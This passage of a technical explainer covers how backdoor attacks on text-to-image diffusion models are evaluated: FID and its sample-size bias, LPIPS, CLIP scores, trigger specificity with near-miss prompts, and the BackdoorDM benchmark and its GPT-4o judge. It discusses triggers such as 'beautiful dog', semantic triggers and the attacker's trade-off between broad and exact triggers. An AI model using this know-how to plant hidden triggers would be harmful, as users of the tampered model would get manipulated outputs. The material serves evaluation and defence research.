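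A tester could reduce this problem by also scoring each image against the original prompt and subtracting that score. The umbrella would add about the same amount to both scores, so the difference would depend mostly on whether the animal looked more like a cat or a dog.

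## How is damage to ordinary images measured?

Planting a backdoor means retraining or editing a model, which can make its ordinary images worse. Papers on these attacks mostly measure this damage with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An ordinary image, unlike a triggered one, has no target to match, so FID compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images.

### How FID works

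The tester first runs every image in both sets through Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, and keeps the 2,048 numbers from its final pooling layer. These features describe textures, shapes and objects instead of single pixels. For each set, the tester then computes the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A mean and a covariance matrix define a Gaussian, in this case a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions. FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

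FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average features of the two sets differ. The second grows when the images in one set vary more than those in the other, or vary in different ways. Sets with the same mean and covariance score 0.

### What has to match before two scores are comparable

A smaller set of images gives a higher FID, even when the images are real photographs. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, compared sets of ImageNet photographs with the full training set of 1.2 million that they came from. The FID should have been almost 0, but it was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. This happens because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate, and the errors in them add to the distance instead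 of cancelling out.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that this bias shrinks in proportion to the number of images N:

FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N

The three ImageNet scores fit this formula well, with K at about 41,000 and FID_∞ at about 0.03. A tester can therefore measure FID at several values of N and extrapolate to an unlimited number of images. Using the same N for every model is not enough for a fair comparison, because K depends on the generator. In one of Chong and Forsyth's tests, two generators with the same architecture swapped ranks depending on how many images were used to compute the score. More recent estimators need fewer images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refined extrapolation from 10,000 images was about as accurate as the original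 extrapolation from 50,000.

The number of generated images varies between studies. Chou and colleagues compared 10,000 generated images with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and Lin and colleagues also generated 10,000. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) used 30,000 COCO prompts, with one image for each.

The reference set and the code that resizes the images also have to be the same. Inception-v3 normally takes 299-by-299-pixel images, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged about ninefold in each direction and Stable Diffusion's have to be shrunk. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) lists the downsampling method among the subtle flaws that can affect FID. Lin and colleagues used standard Python libraries with their default settings, which at least lets others repeat the calculation.

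The sampler and its number of steps also affect the score. When Lin and colleagues switched a BadDiffusion model from the DDPM sampler to DDIM, its FID on clean noise fell from 18.21 to 14.46. That difference is large enough to hide the effect of an attack or be mistaken for one.

### The change from the model before the attack

Because so many choices affect FID, the useful number is the difference in FID between the backdoored model and the same model before the attack, with the same clean noise or clean prompts and everything else held fixed. Subtracting also removes much of the small-sample bias if K is similar for the two models, which seems likely after light fine-tuning but less so after heavy retraining.

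The difference in FID can be negative, meaning that the backdoored model scores better than the clean one. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model to plant their backdoor, and at poisoning rates below 30 per cent its FID was better than the original's. On celebrity faces, a model with a poisoning rate of 50 per cent had an FID about 10 per cent better than the clean model's. The backdoor itself probably did not improve the images, since the attacked model had 50 or 100 extra passes through the training data and the clean model had none. A fairer baseline would be a clean model with the same extra training but no poisoned examples, which would separate the effect of the backdoor from that of fine-tuning.

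The tables by Lin and colleagues give FID for the attacked models but not for the clean ones, and clean scores from other papers may not be comparable. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, report an FID of 14.6 for a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, while most of the attacked versions in the dog-to-cat test by Lin and colleagues scored between 17.7 and 19.3. This does not show that the attacks raised FID by three to five points, because the score also depends on the number of photographs used. In the ImageNet test, using 10,000 photographs instead of 50,000 added 3.3 points by itself.

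### A leak that FID hardly registers

Even a careful before-and-after comparison can miss the fault that matters most in a backdoor, which is that it sometimes activates without its trigger. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each image has only one feature, and that its values in the reference set follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula then becomes

Distance = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

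Now suppose a backdoor leaks and turns 1 per cent of ordinary outputs into the target, whose feature value is 3. The mean rises to 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. The average squared value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08, so the variance is 1.08 − 0.03² = 1.0791 and the standard deviation is 1.0388. The distance is 0.03² + 0.0388², or about 0.0024.

Another model has no leak but gives every picture a slight colour cast, which shifts the feature by 0.1. Its distance is 0.1² = 0.01, four times that of the leaking model, even though nobody would mind the cast.

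| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% of outputs become the target | 0.03 | 1.039 | 0.0024 |
| 2% of outputs become the target | 0.06 | 1.075 | 0.0093 |
| Every output shifts by 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.0100 |

The leaking model still scores better when one output in 50 is the target, which a user would probably notice within an afternoon.

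How far this applies to real images depends on the target. If the target were ten standard deviations away instead of three, a 1 per cent leak would give a distance of about 0.18, far more than the colour cast. FID may therefore react to a cartoon cat among faces, but it is much less sensitive to a leak whose target looks like ordinary training data. In a similar test with 50,000 real photographs, Vashist and colleagues raised the share of 100 ImageNet classes from 10 to 20 per cent, reducing the share of the other 900. A tenth of the images now came from the wrong group, but FID rose only from 0.76 to 1.32.

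### Criticisms of FID for text-to-image models

FID does not depend on the prompt. If a damaged model generated exactly the right set of images but matched each one to the wrong prompt, its FID would not change.

A second objection to FID is that its features come from Inception-v3, which was trained on ImageNet. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) suggests that a more general network could make FID more reliable for models that generate things ImageNet doesn't cover. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Stein and colleagues that Inception features agree poorly with human judgments of modern generators.

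FID can also worsen when image quality improves. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, more denoising steps raise the score from ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer, but also raise FID on COCO. Lee and Kim traced two-thirds of the FID increase to a single direction in the feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. COCO photographs tend to be cluttered, while Stable Diffusion tends to draw simpler scenes, which get simpler still with more steps. With some other reference sets, the same change lowers FID. An attack that makes ordinary pictures slightly more cluttered could therefore improve FID on COCO without improving anything users care about.

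Researchers have proposed several replacements. One keeps the Fréchet formula but takes the features from DINOv2, a newer vision network. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps the Inception features but drops the Gaussians. It averages a similarity function k over pairs of images, within each set and between the sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are images from one set, y and y′ are images from the other, and E means the average. This distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, can be estimated without FID's small-sample bias, although Chong and Forsyth note that KID varies more between runs. CMMD uses the same formula with CLIP features. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports CMMD and the DINOv2 version alongside FID, which seems sensible while none of them has become the standard.

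*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID's behaviour depends on the reference set, and that switching to KID or DINOv2 features did not remove this dependence. For rare leaks, KID and CMMD may do worse than FID. If a model's ordinary images match the reference perfectly and a share p of them turns into the target, MMD² is p² times the MMD² between ordinary images and the target, so a 1 per cent leak produces only one ten-thousandth of that value.

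### Same prompt, same seed

A tester who has both the clean and the backdoored model can compare them image by image. The tester gives both models the same prompt and starting noise, then measures how different the two images look. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, that noise must also be the same for both models.

The usual measure is LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018. It runs two images through a trained network, compares their features at several layers, and weights the differences to match people's judgments of similarity. Identical images score 0. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization*, LPIPS responds mostly to colour and texture, while another measure, DreamSim, better captures layout, pose and content.

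LPIPS and FID can give different rankings of which attack does less damage. In the dog-to-cat test by Lin and colleagues, EvilEdit had the best FID, 17.67, but an LPIPS of 0.178. The attack based on Textual Inversion had a slightly worse FID of 18.44 but an LPIPS of only 0.0055. Textual Inversion does not change the denoising network, so prompts without the added word should give almost the same pictures as before.

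If the Textual Inversion model is practically unchanged on ordinary prompts, the clean model would probably have scored an FID of about 18.4 in the same test, which can stand in for the missing baseline. By that baseline, EvilEdit changed the pictures visibly without making FID worse, while the DreamBooth attack did serious damage, with an FID of 38.25 and an LPIPS of 0.588. Lee and Kim measured 14.6 for the same version of Stable Diffusion, almost four points lower, so subtracting their figure would have counted a difference between the tests as damage from every attack.

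LPIPS measures change, which isn't always damage. A small edit to a network can turn a brown dog facing left into an equally good one facing right, which would give a high LPIPS score. Scores close to 0 are the most informative, because they mean the backdoored model is nearly the same as the clean one on the test prompts.

The average can also hide a leak. If 1 per cent of pairs scored 0.7 because one picture in each had become the target, the mean would rise by only 0.007. But in a test of 1,000 pairs, those ten would probably be among the highest scores, so a tester could find them quickly by sorting the pairs by score and checking the worst ones.

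### Does the picture still match the prompt?

The CLIP score from the previous section, computed between clean prompts and the images made from them, measures how well the images match their prompts, which FID does not. Lin and colleagues compute it from 1,000 COCO prompts and call it the benign CLIP score. It would fall if a model began to ignore its prompts, even if every picture looked perfect.

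The CLIP score detects large failures better than small ones. In the dog-to-cat test, four of the five attacked models scored between 27.0 and 27.4, although their LPIPS ranged from 0.0055 to 0.213. The fifth, attacked through DreamBooth, scored 24.4. CLIP is also poor at detecting visual flaws or lack of variety. A slightly grainy image of a dog still matches a prompt for a dog, and a model that drew the same dog for every prompt about dogs could score well.

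### Precision and recall

Precision and recall separate two faults that FID combines, unrealistic pictures and missing variety. Precision works like the attack precision described earlier, except that the spheres surround real pictures of every kind instead of only the target class. Recall swaps the two sets:

Recall = (real pictures inside a sphere around a generated picture) / (all real pictures)

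Precision should fall when a model produces blurred or distorted images, and recall should fall when it stops producing certain kinds of image. Vashist and colleagues tested this by using 50,000 real photographs in place of generated images and changing which ones they included. Because all the images were real, precision should stay the same throughout.

| Photographs used in place of generated images | FID | Precision | Recall |
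|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.757 | 0.711 |
| 100 classes make up 90% | 26.64 | 0.768 | 0.740 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.752 | 0.362 |
| 10,000 photographs, each used five times | 3.47 | 0.756 | 0.000 |

Recall roughly halved when 900 classes were missing, as it should. But it rose slightly when those classes shrank to a tenth of the images, because a few examples of each class were enough to cover the real images. With five copies of every image, recall dropped to zero because each image's nearest neighbours were its own copies, which gave its sphere a radius of zero.

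The scores also depend heavily on how many neighbours are used to set the size of the spheres. For one generator, going from one neighbour to three raised precision from 0.52 to 0.78. Papers therefore have to state the number of neighbours along with the feature network.

Vashist and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 photographs and compared them with the originals. The damage became visible, but precision computed with DINOv2 features stayed at 1.00. This test probably makes precision look like a worse measure than it is, because the reference set contained the original of every damaged photograph, and generated images have no such originals.

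Their alternative, the Chamfer distance, replaces the spheres with two averages: the distance from each generated picture to the nearest real one, and the distance from each real picture to the nearest generated one. Both averages rose steadily in the noise test.

A backdoor that leaks into 1 per cent of ordinary outputs can lower precision by at most one percentage point. The distances used to compute the Chamfer score are more useful here because each belongs to one image, so a tester can look at the generated images farthest from any real one. This should reveal a cat generated by a face model, but not an unwanted horse from a CIFAR-10 model, because the horse looks like the real horses in the reference set. Finding that kind of leak requires counting how often the target appears without the trigger.

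## How can a test show that only the trigger activates the backdoor?

To measure trigger specificity, or whether only the exact trigger activates the backdoor, a tester has to count how often the target appears without that trigger. Scores for target fidelity and clean quality don't measure this.

### Three sets of inputs

A complete test uses inputs with the exact trigger, inputs with no trigger, and near misses, which contain something close to the trigger.

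| Exact trigger | Kind of near miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Beautiful dog" | Part of the trigger | "Beautiful horse" |
| "Beautiful dog" | Synonym | "Pretty dog" |
| "Beautiful dog" | Trigger word in another context | "A dog on a beautiful beach" |
| Cyrillic o | Similar character | Greek o |
| Eyeglasses added to the noise | Weaker pattern | The same eyeglasses at half strength |

The three sets should otherwise be as similar as possible. A tester can take 1,000 captions and write three versions of each, so that any difference in the results comes from the trigger. Ordinary captions alone are not enough, because very few of them contain a near miss.

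The choice of ordinary prompts also affects whether a test detects accidental activation. For the text-encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues, Lin and colleagues list an accented o (ô) as the trigger. That letter occurs in French words such as "hôtel", so a French user could activate the backdoor by accident. Testing with the English captions in their evaluation would not reveal this.

### Subtracting the clean model

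For each set S, the activation rate is

A_S = (inputs in S that produce the target) / (all inputs in S)

The tester then runs a clean model on the same inputs, with the same seeds, and calculates its rate B_S in the same way. The excess is

E_S = A_S − B_S

For inputs without the exact trigger, this excess is the false activation rate. Evaluators should calculate it separately for ordinary inputs and near misses.

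The subtraction is necessary because an untampered generator sometimes draws a cat when asked for a dog, and the judge sometimes mistakes a dog for a cat. Rewording a prompt can also change what a clean model draws. When Lin and colleagues replaced words with synonyms as a defence, the success rate of BadT2I, the attack by Zhai and colleagues, rose from 40.3 to 83.3 per cent. Its trigger is an invisible character, which synonym replacement would normally leave in place. The new wording may have strengthened the backdoor or produced cats by itself. Testing the same reworded prompts on a clean model would have distinguished these explanations.

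*Tuning Just Enough*, which applies the method of Struppek and colleagues to Stable Diffusion 3, reports results for a clean model. The clean model's success rate was 0 for all four kinds of target: a whole scene, an object, a style and an action. The backdoored models scored between 76 and 100 per cent, so almost all of their success rate was due to the attack.

### A worked example

Suppose a backdoor is meant to turn dogs into cats. A tester generates 1,000 images from each set and finds cats in 960 of the triggered images, 2 of the ordinary ones and 300 of the near misses. A clean model produces cats in 2 of its 1,000 images on every set.

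| Input | Backdoored model | 95% interval | Clean model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 96.0% | 95–97% | 0.2% | 95.8 points |
| No trigger | 0.2% | 0.02–0.7% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Near miss | 30.0% | 27–33% | 0.2% | 29.8 points |

With a 96 per cent success rate, the backdoor is reliable for the attacker, who can try again with another seed after a failure. Near misses sometimes activate it too, so it sometimes works even if someone changes the prompt slightly, but it is also easier to discover.

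The excess of 0 means that an innocent user gets no more unwanted cats than with a clean model, as long as their prompts don't resemble the trigger. If 1 per cent of real prompts were near misses, the overall rate of unwanted cats would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5 per cent.

Near misses are the most useful prompts for a defender searching for the trigger, because an approximate guess may be enough to activate the backdoor. If each near miss has a 30 per cent chance of producing a cat, ten of them have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one. But 30 per cent is an average. If synonyms always activated the backdoor and similar characters never did, a defender could find it with one synonym but never with similar characters. A paper should therefore report each kind of near miss separately.

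### What a count of zero allows

If the true activation rate is p, the chance of seeing no activations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero:

p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 trials produce no activations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 unwanted images in every million. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an activation. The trials need to use different prompts rather than repeat a few prompts with many seeds.

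The same limit applies to the clean model. *Tuning Just Enough* used 50 captions for its whole-scene and style tests. If a given target appears zero times out of 50, its true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. That uncertainty hardly matters next to a success rate of 98 per cent, but it would be far too large for detecting a small leak.

The test needs to be even larger if clean models often produce the target. For example, about 10 per cent of the images from a clean CIFAR-10 model should be horses. If a leak raised this to 11 per cent, the tester would need about 7,000 images from each model to distinguish the difference from chance. Giving both models the same starting noise should reduce this number, because the tester could look only at the images that changed.

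### Weaker patterns in the noise

For noise triggers, testing with noise that nearly matches the trigger can reveal unintended activations that are too rare to find with ordinary inputs. In the first section's example, ordinary noise would have to match the trigger almost nine standard deviations better than average to look like it.

If the backdoor activates whenever the match is at least half as strong as the full trigger's, the threshold falls to 4.3 standard deviations, which ordinary noise exceeds about once in 130,000 images. If a quarter of the strength is enough, the threshold is 2.2 standard deviations, and 1.5 per cent of ordinary images would become the target.

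If a backdoor activates without its trigger once in 130,000 images, a test with 10,000 ordinary images would probably miss it. But if the tester added the trigger at half strength, about half the outputs would be the target, and the problem would be obvious after a few images. Real networks may not respond to such a simple threshold, so a tester should measure the activation rate at several strengths. Lin and colleagues report MSE and FID for their noise-triggered attacks, but no results for weakened triggers.

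### What the benchmark leaves out

The main tables in BackdoorDM don't include near-miss tests for text triggers or a false activation rate either. For ordinary prompts, Lin and colleagues report an accuracy score, the share of requested details that GPT-4o finds in the image. If a requested dog is missing, the score falls by the same amount whether the model drew a cat, which is the backdoor's target, or a horse. As with FID, the tables give no score for a clean model. Part of this would be easy to fix, because GPT-4o already checks whether triggered images contain a cat and could check the ordinary images too.

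The synonym defence in the appendix, which replaces words in the prompt with synonyms, is the closest thing to a near-miss test. For EvilEdit, whose trigger is "beautiful dog", it reduced the success rate only from 61.1 to 45.0 per cent. This suggests the backdoor also responds to similar phrases, although some prompts may have kept the original trigger.

Chew and colleagues found more direct evidence that words similar in meaning to the trigger can also activate a text backdoor. In one example, the trigger "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, and so does "pretty neko", which uses the Japanese word for cat. They also tested EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen". Its success rate stayed at 100 per cent when they replaced words with synonyms, and at 99 to 100 per cent when a language model paraphrased the prompts. Since "mb" is not an ordinary word, it may have remained in some of the altered prompts.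 Chew and colleagues were testing defences and did not separate prompts that still contained the trigger from those that didn't, so these figures are not false activation rates.

### When the trigger is a meaning

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed near-miss test. Its trigger is a meaning, such as a cat in a yard chasing a butterfly, that can be expressed in many ways. One of its targets is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. GPT-5 wrote 100 new versions of the trigger sentence, and all of them activated the backdoor.

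They then removed or changed parts of the meaning, with 100 prompts for each kind of change, and measured what they call the false trigger rate. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model from the same family.

| Change to the meaning | Example | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
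| No object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No scene | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | "The cat is in the yard" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Three parts missing | "A cat is sleeping on a sofa" | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | A caption about a jet | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts that described a butterfly but no cat activated the backdoor. People could easily write such prompts, and just as easily ask for the full scene with the cat.

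Chen and colleagues also give much lower overall rates of 3.04 per cent for SD 1.5 and 5.72 per cent for SDXL. These come from fragments of the trigger sentences, and the model was trained to ignore such fragments. The table is a better guide to how the backdoor behaves on prompts people might write.

They conclude that prompts less similar to the trigger generally activate the backdoor less often, but the relationship is loose. On SDXL, prompts without a subject activated the backdoor 37.8 per cent of the time and prompts describing a similar scene 8.0 per cent, although both groups had the same average CLIP similarity to the trigger, 0.91. A tester therefore can't use a similarity score in place of generating the images.

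Chen and colleagues do not report how often a clean model produces the target. That rate is probably close to zero for an astronaut on Mars, so the omission makes little difference. The small size of the test is a bigger limitation, because even with zero activations from 100 unrelated prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

### Many triggers in one model

Testing a model with several backdoors requires further near misses, such as prompts that combine the right trigger with the wrong subject. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attackers who tampered with the same model one after another, together planting 500 pairs of concepts with an attack called Hydra. Each trigger is supposed to work only with its assigned concept. In one pair, a trigger next to "sunglass" produces a sandwich.

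With all 500 pairs in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack success rate on prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, was 97.5 per cent according to human judges and 95.1 per cent according to CLIP. The judges found that 96.6 per cent of images from ordinary prompts matched the request, compared with 100 per cent for a clean model.

There is much less evidence for specificity. Wang and colleagues show example pictures in which wrong triggers leave the image normal and the correct one produces its target, and others in which different triggers turn the same concept into different targets. They don't report how often this happens, and accuracy on ordinary prompts can't show it because those prompts contain no triggers. If each pair had its own trigger, there would be 249,500 ways to combine a trigger with the wrong concept. Testing all of them would take a lot of computation,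 but a random sample of 3,000 with no activations would put the overall activation rate below about 0.1 per cent.

### Exact triggers and broad ones

Users are unlikely to set off an exact trigger by accident, but it may stop working when someone rewords the prompt. An attacker can use a broader trigger that survives rewording, but more ordinary prompts will then activate the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues adjusted this balance with a training penalty on false activations. On SD 1.5, the strongest penalty reduced the false trigger rate on sentence fragments from 77.78 per cent with no penalty to 0.30 per cent, and the attack success rate from 100 to 95.86 per cent. On SDXL, the strongest penalty produced more false activations and fewer successful attacks than a moderate one. A stronger penalty therefore doesn't always improve precision, and precision can improve without making the attack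 less reliable.

Which kind of trigger is harder to find depends on how the defender searches. Chen and colleagues argue that fixed words and characters are easy to find because a defender can try them one by one. This is realistic for single characters, since Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, has roughly 150,000. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

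If a trigger combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene, a defender who considers 100 options for each part has 100 million combinations to search. But on SDXL, the backdoor still activated in 30 per cent of prompts that left out the scene. The defender could therefore leave out the scene and search one million combinations, generating a few images for each.

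## How does the BackdoorDM benchmark score an attack, and can its AI judge be trusted?

BackdoorDM runs nine attacks and four defences from one code base, so differences between scores come from the methods rather than from how each paper tested its own. The attacks on noise include BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, and those on text include BadT2I, EvilEdit and the text-encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues. When the target is an object, a patch or a style, GPT-4o decides whether an attack worked, which means many of the benchmark's results depend on GPT-4o's accuracy.

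Lin and colleagues released the first version of BackdoorDM in February 2025 and a revision in July, and the final paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The BackdoorDM scores given here come from the February version, which names GPT-4o as the judge. The abstract of the NeurIPS version describes the judge only as a "multimodal large language model", meaning a language model that also accepts images.

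### One objective and three groups of scores

Lin and colleagues describe all nine attacks with a single objective, a quantity that the attacker tries to make as small as possible. In outline, it is

Total loss = text-trigger loss + noise-trigger loss + clean loss

The text-trigger loss is small when prompts that contain the trigger lead to the target, and the noise-trigger loss is small when starting noise that contains the trigger does. The clean loss is small when the model handles ordinary inputs correctly. An attack that uses only one kind of trigger omits the loss for the other. BadDiffusion, for example, has no prompt, so it needs only the noise-trigger loss and the clean loss.

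This objective describes the attacks' goal rather than their method, so it also fits attacks that change very different parts of a model. But it has no term for inputs that resemble the trigger, so an attack that follows only these three terms is not penalized for activating on them.

The benchmark's scores fall into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with the trigger | Whether the target appears and the rest of the prompt survives | ASR, PSR, MSE, target CLIP score |
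| Performance without the trigger | Whether ordinary images are still good | Clean accuracy, FID, LPIPS, benign CLIP score |
| Cost | What the attacker has to spend | Running time, amount of data |

The first two groups correspond to target fidelity and clean quality, and neither covers trigger specificity. The third indicates who could carry out the attack, since far more people could run one that takes minutes and needs no pictures than one that needs thousands of pictures and days of computing. Running times from separate papers are hard to compare because the hardware differs, so a shared code base is especially useful here.

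BackdoorDM tests attacks on unconditional models mainly with a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10. For text-to-image models, it mainly uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts from COCO, and some tests repeat the attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0. It calculates FID from 10,000 generated images. Using the same settings makes the scores comparable, but an attack might rank differently on another model or dataset.

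### How GPT-4o scores a picture

Lin and colleagues illustrate the judging procedure with the prompt "Three black dogs running on the beach". GPT-4o extracts the objects that the prompt asks for, then answers yes-or-no questions about whether the image shows them. The score is the share of answers that are yes. If the questions covered dogs, the number three, the colour black, running and a beach, an image of three brown dogs running on a beach would score 80 per cent, because it shows four of the five details.

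Averaging this score over images made without the trigger gives the clean accuracy:

Clean accuracy = average of (details found / details requested), without the trigger

Images made with the trigger get two scores:

ASR = (triggered images in which GPT-4o finds the target) / (all triggered images)

PSR = average of (unrelated details found / unrelated details requested), with the trigger

In the dog-to-cat test, ASR depends on whether the image contains a cat. PSR covers the other details and excludes the dog, because the attack is supposed to remove it.

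If the judge is asked only whether a cat is present, an image with both a dog and a cat passes, even though the attacker wanted the cat to replace the dog. BackdoorDM treats adding an object and replacing one as different kinds of target, but the question doesn't distinguish between them. The hypothetical example below shows four images that a triggered version of the beach prompt might produce. It assumes that the judge applies the number and colour to whatever animals appear.

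| Triggered image | Is there a cat? | Other details kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three black cats running on a beach | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Two black dogs and a black cat running on a beach | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| One ginger cat asleep on a sofa | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| Three black dogs running on a beach | No | 4 of 4 |
| **Score** | **ASR 75%** | **PSR 75%** |

Only the first image is what the attacker wanted, but both scores are 75 per cent. A stricter test would add a question about whether a dog is present and count the images that pass every question.

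The example also shows why a high PSR alone isn't evidence that an attack worked. The last image keeps all four details because the attack failed. When Lin and colleagues ran BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack on Stable Diffusion 2.0, it had a PSR of 92.0 per cent and an ASR of 8.3 per cent. Most of the resulting images were presumably ordinary pictures of dogs.

Failed attacks can also raise a low PSR, such as the text-encoder attack's 5.5 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the 3.2 per cent of images without a cat were ordinary pictures, they would have kept about 83 per cent of their details, that model's clean accuracy. They would account for about half of the PSR, and the images with a cat would have kept only about 3 per cent of the other details.

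A model's PSR is better judged against its clean accuracy than against 100 per cent, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 often leaves out details even without a backdoor. EvilEdit had a PSR of 85.3 per cent and a clean accuracy of 83.0 per cent. The two scores cover slightly different details, but they suggest that EvilEdit's triggered images followed the rest of the prompt about as well as its ordinary images did.

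### GPT-4o compared with the ImageNet classifier

Lin and colleagues also measured ASR with ViT, the ImageNet classifier used in the EvilEdit paper. The rates measured with GPT-4o are higher than those measured with ViT for all five dog-to-cat attacks, but the size of the difference varies widely.

| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ASR with ViT | ASR with GPT-4o | ViT rate divided by GPT-4o rate | PSR |
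|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder (Struppek and colleagues) | 95.4% | 96.8% | 0.99 | 5.5% |
| Textual Inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 0.86 | 30.3% |
| DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 0.84 | 60.2% |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 0.62 | 82.2% |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 0.61 | 85.3% |

The more of the original scene an attack preserves, the lower ViT's rate is relative to GPT-4o's. If the two were unrelated, the rankings of five attacks would match this closely only once in 120 times. The likely reason is that ViT gives each image a single label, which may describe something in the scene other than the attack's target. Scoring with ViT therefore penalises an attack for leaving the scene intact, which a careful attacker would want to do.

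GPT-4o may also report cats that aren't there, especially in busy scenes, but this would probably explain little of its higher score for EvilEdit. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, it found a cat in only 8.3 per cent of BadT2I's images, although their scenes were mostly intact. Even if every one of those cats was a mistake, the same error rate would account for at most about 3.5 of EvilEdit's 61.1 percentage points. That would leave 57.6 per cent, still far above ViT's 37.1 per cent.

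This argument holds only if GPT-4o makes similar mistakes on images from both attacks, which may not be true. EvilEdit might produce more animals that are part dog and part cat, and GPT-4o might accept many of them. Still, ViT recognises only about half of the ordinary dogs in clean images, so GPT-4o seems to be the better judge.

Chance is a smaller concern. The ASRs are all multiples of 0.1 per cent, which suggests each test used 1,000 images. The margin of error would then be about 3 points for each rate and 4 points for the difference between two rates. EvilEdit's 9.8-point lead over the DreamBooth attack is therefore probably not due to chance, provided GPT-4o is equally accurate on both.

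### How often do such judges agree with people?

The February version of BackdoorDM reports no comparison between GPT-4o's answers and human labels. Most of the evidence on multimodal judges comes from benchmarks that test how well ordinary image generators follow a prompt.

*GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult image prompts, compared its judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with people on 365 questions about generated images. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The judge's answers led to the same pass-or-fail result as the human answers 95.3 per cent of the time.

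That figure depends on evidence grounding, which draws guide lines on the image to help the judge find the relevant objects. *GenOlympiad* tested 117 questions that need this help. The judge agreed with people on 91.5 per cent of them with grounding, but on only 68.4 per cent when the researchers simply asked it the question, as BackdoorDM does.

"Is there a cat?" is much easier to answer than those 117 questions, some of which ask whether dice add up to a given number. GPT-4o's ASR for dog-to-cat is therefore probably more reliable than the 68.4 per cent suggests. PSR and clean accuracy are less certain because they also depend on details such as number and colour. A judge that often miscounts three dogs as four would lower both scores without changing the ASR.

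An AI judge can't be expected to match every human answer, because people don't always agree with each other either. In *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether generators get facts about the world right, five people answered 288 checklist questions about images. All five gave the same answer to 82.6 per cent of the questions, and at least four agreed on 92.7 per cent.

Some of the disagreement is probably about ambiguous images. *GenPuzzle* (2026), which asks generators to draw the solutions to visual puzzles, compared several judges with human scores and concluded that a multimodal judge is good enough for overall scores but that people should review ambiguous images. A dog-to-cat backdoor could produce many of these, since a partly successful swap may leave an animal with features of both. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also draws more distorted animals than the newer generators in these studies, so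 GPT-4o may agree with people less often on BackdoorDM's images.

A multimodal judge still has a clear advantage over the CLIP score. *GenExam* (2025) gives image generators exam-style drawing tasks from different school subjects. Five experts rated 250 of the images, and GPT-5's scores correlated strongly with their ratings, while CLIP scores did not capture whether the drawings were correct. GenExam and BackdoorDM both depend on particular details that an overall similarity score can miss, although an exam diagram is very different from a photograph of a cat.

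### What a judge's mistakes do to the score

Suppose that a judge recognises a share s of the images that contain the target and wrongly reports the target in a share f of those that don't. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

Measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If s is 95 per cent and f is 5 per cent, a true success rate of 60 per cent is measured as 59 per cent, and a true rate of 50 per cent is measured correctly. These errors have little effect on a comparison between two attacks with moderate success rates.

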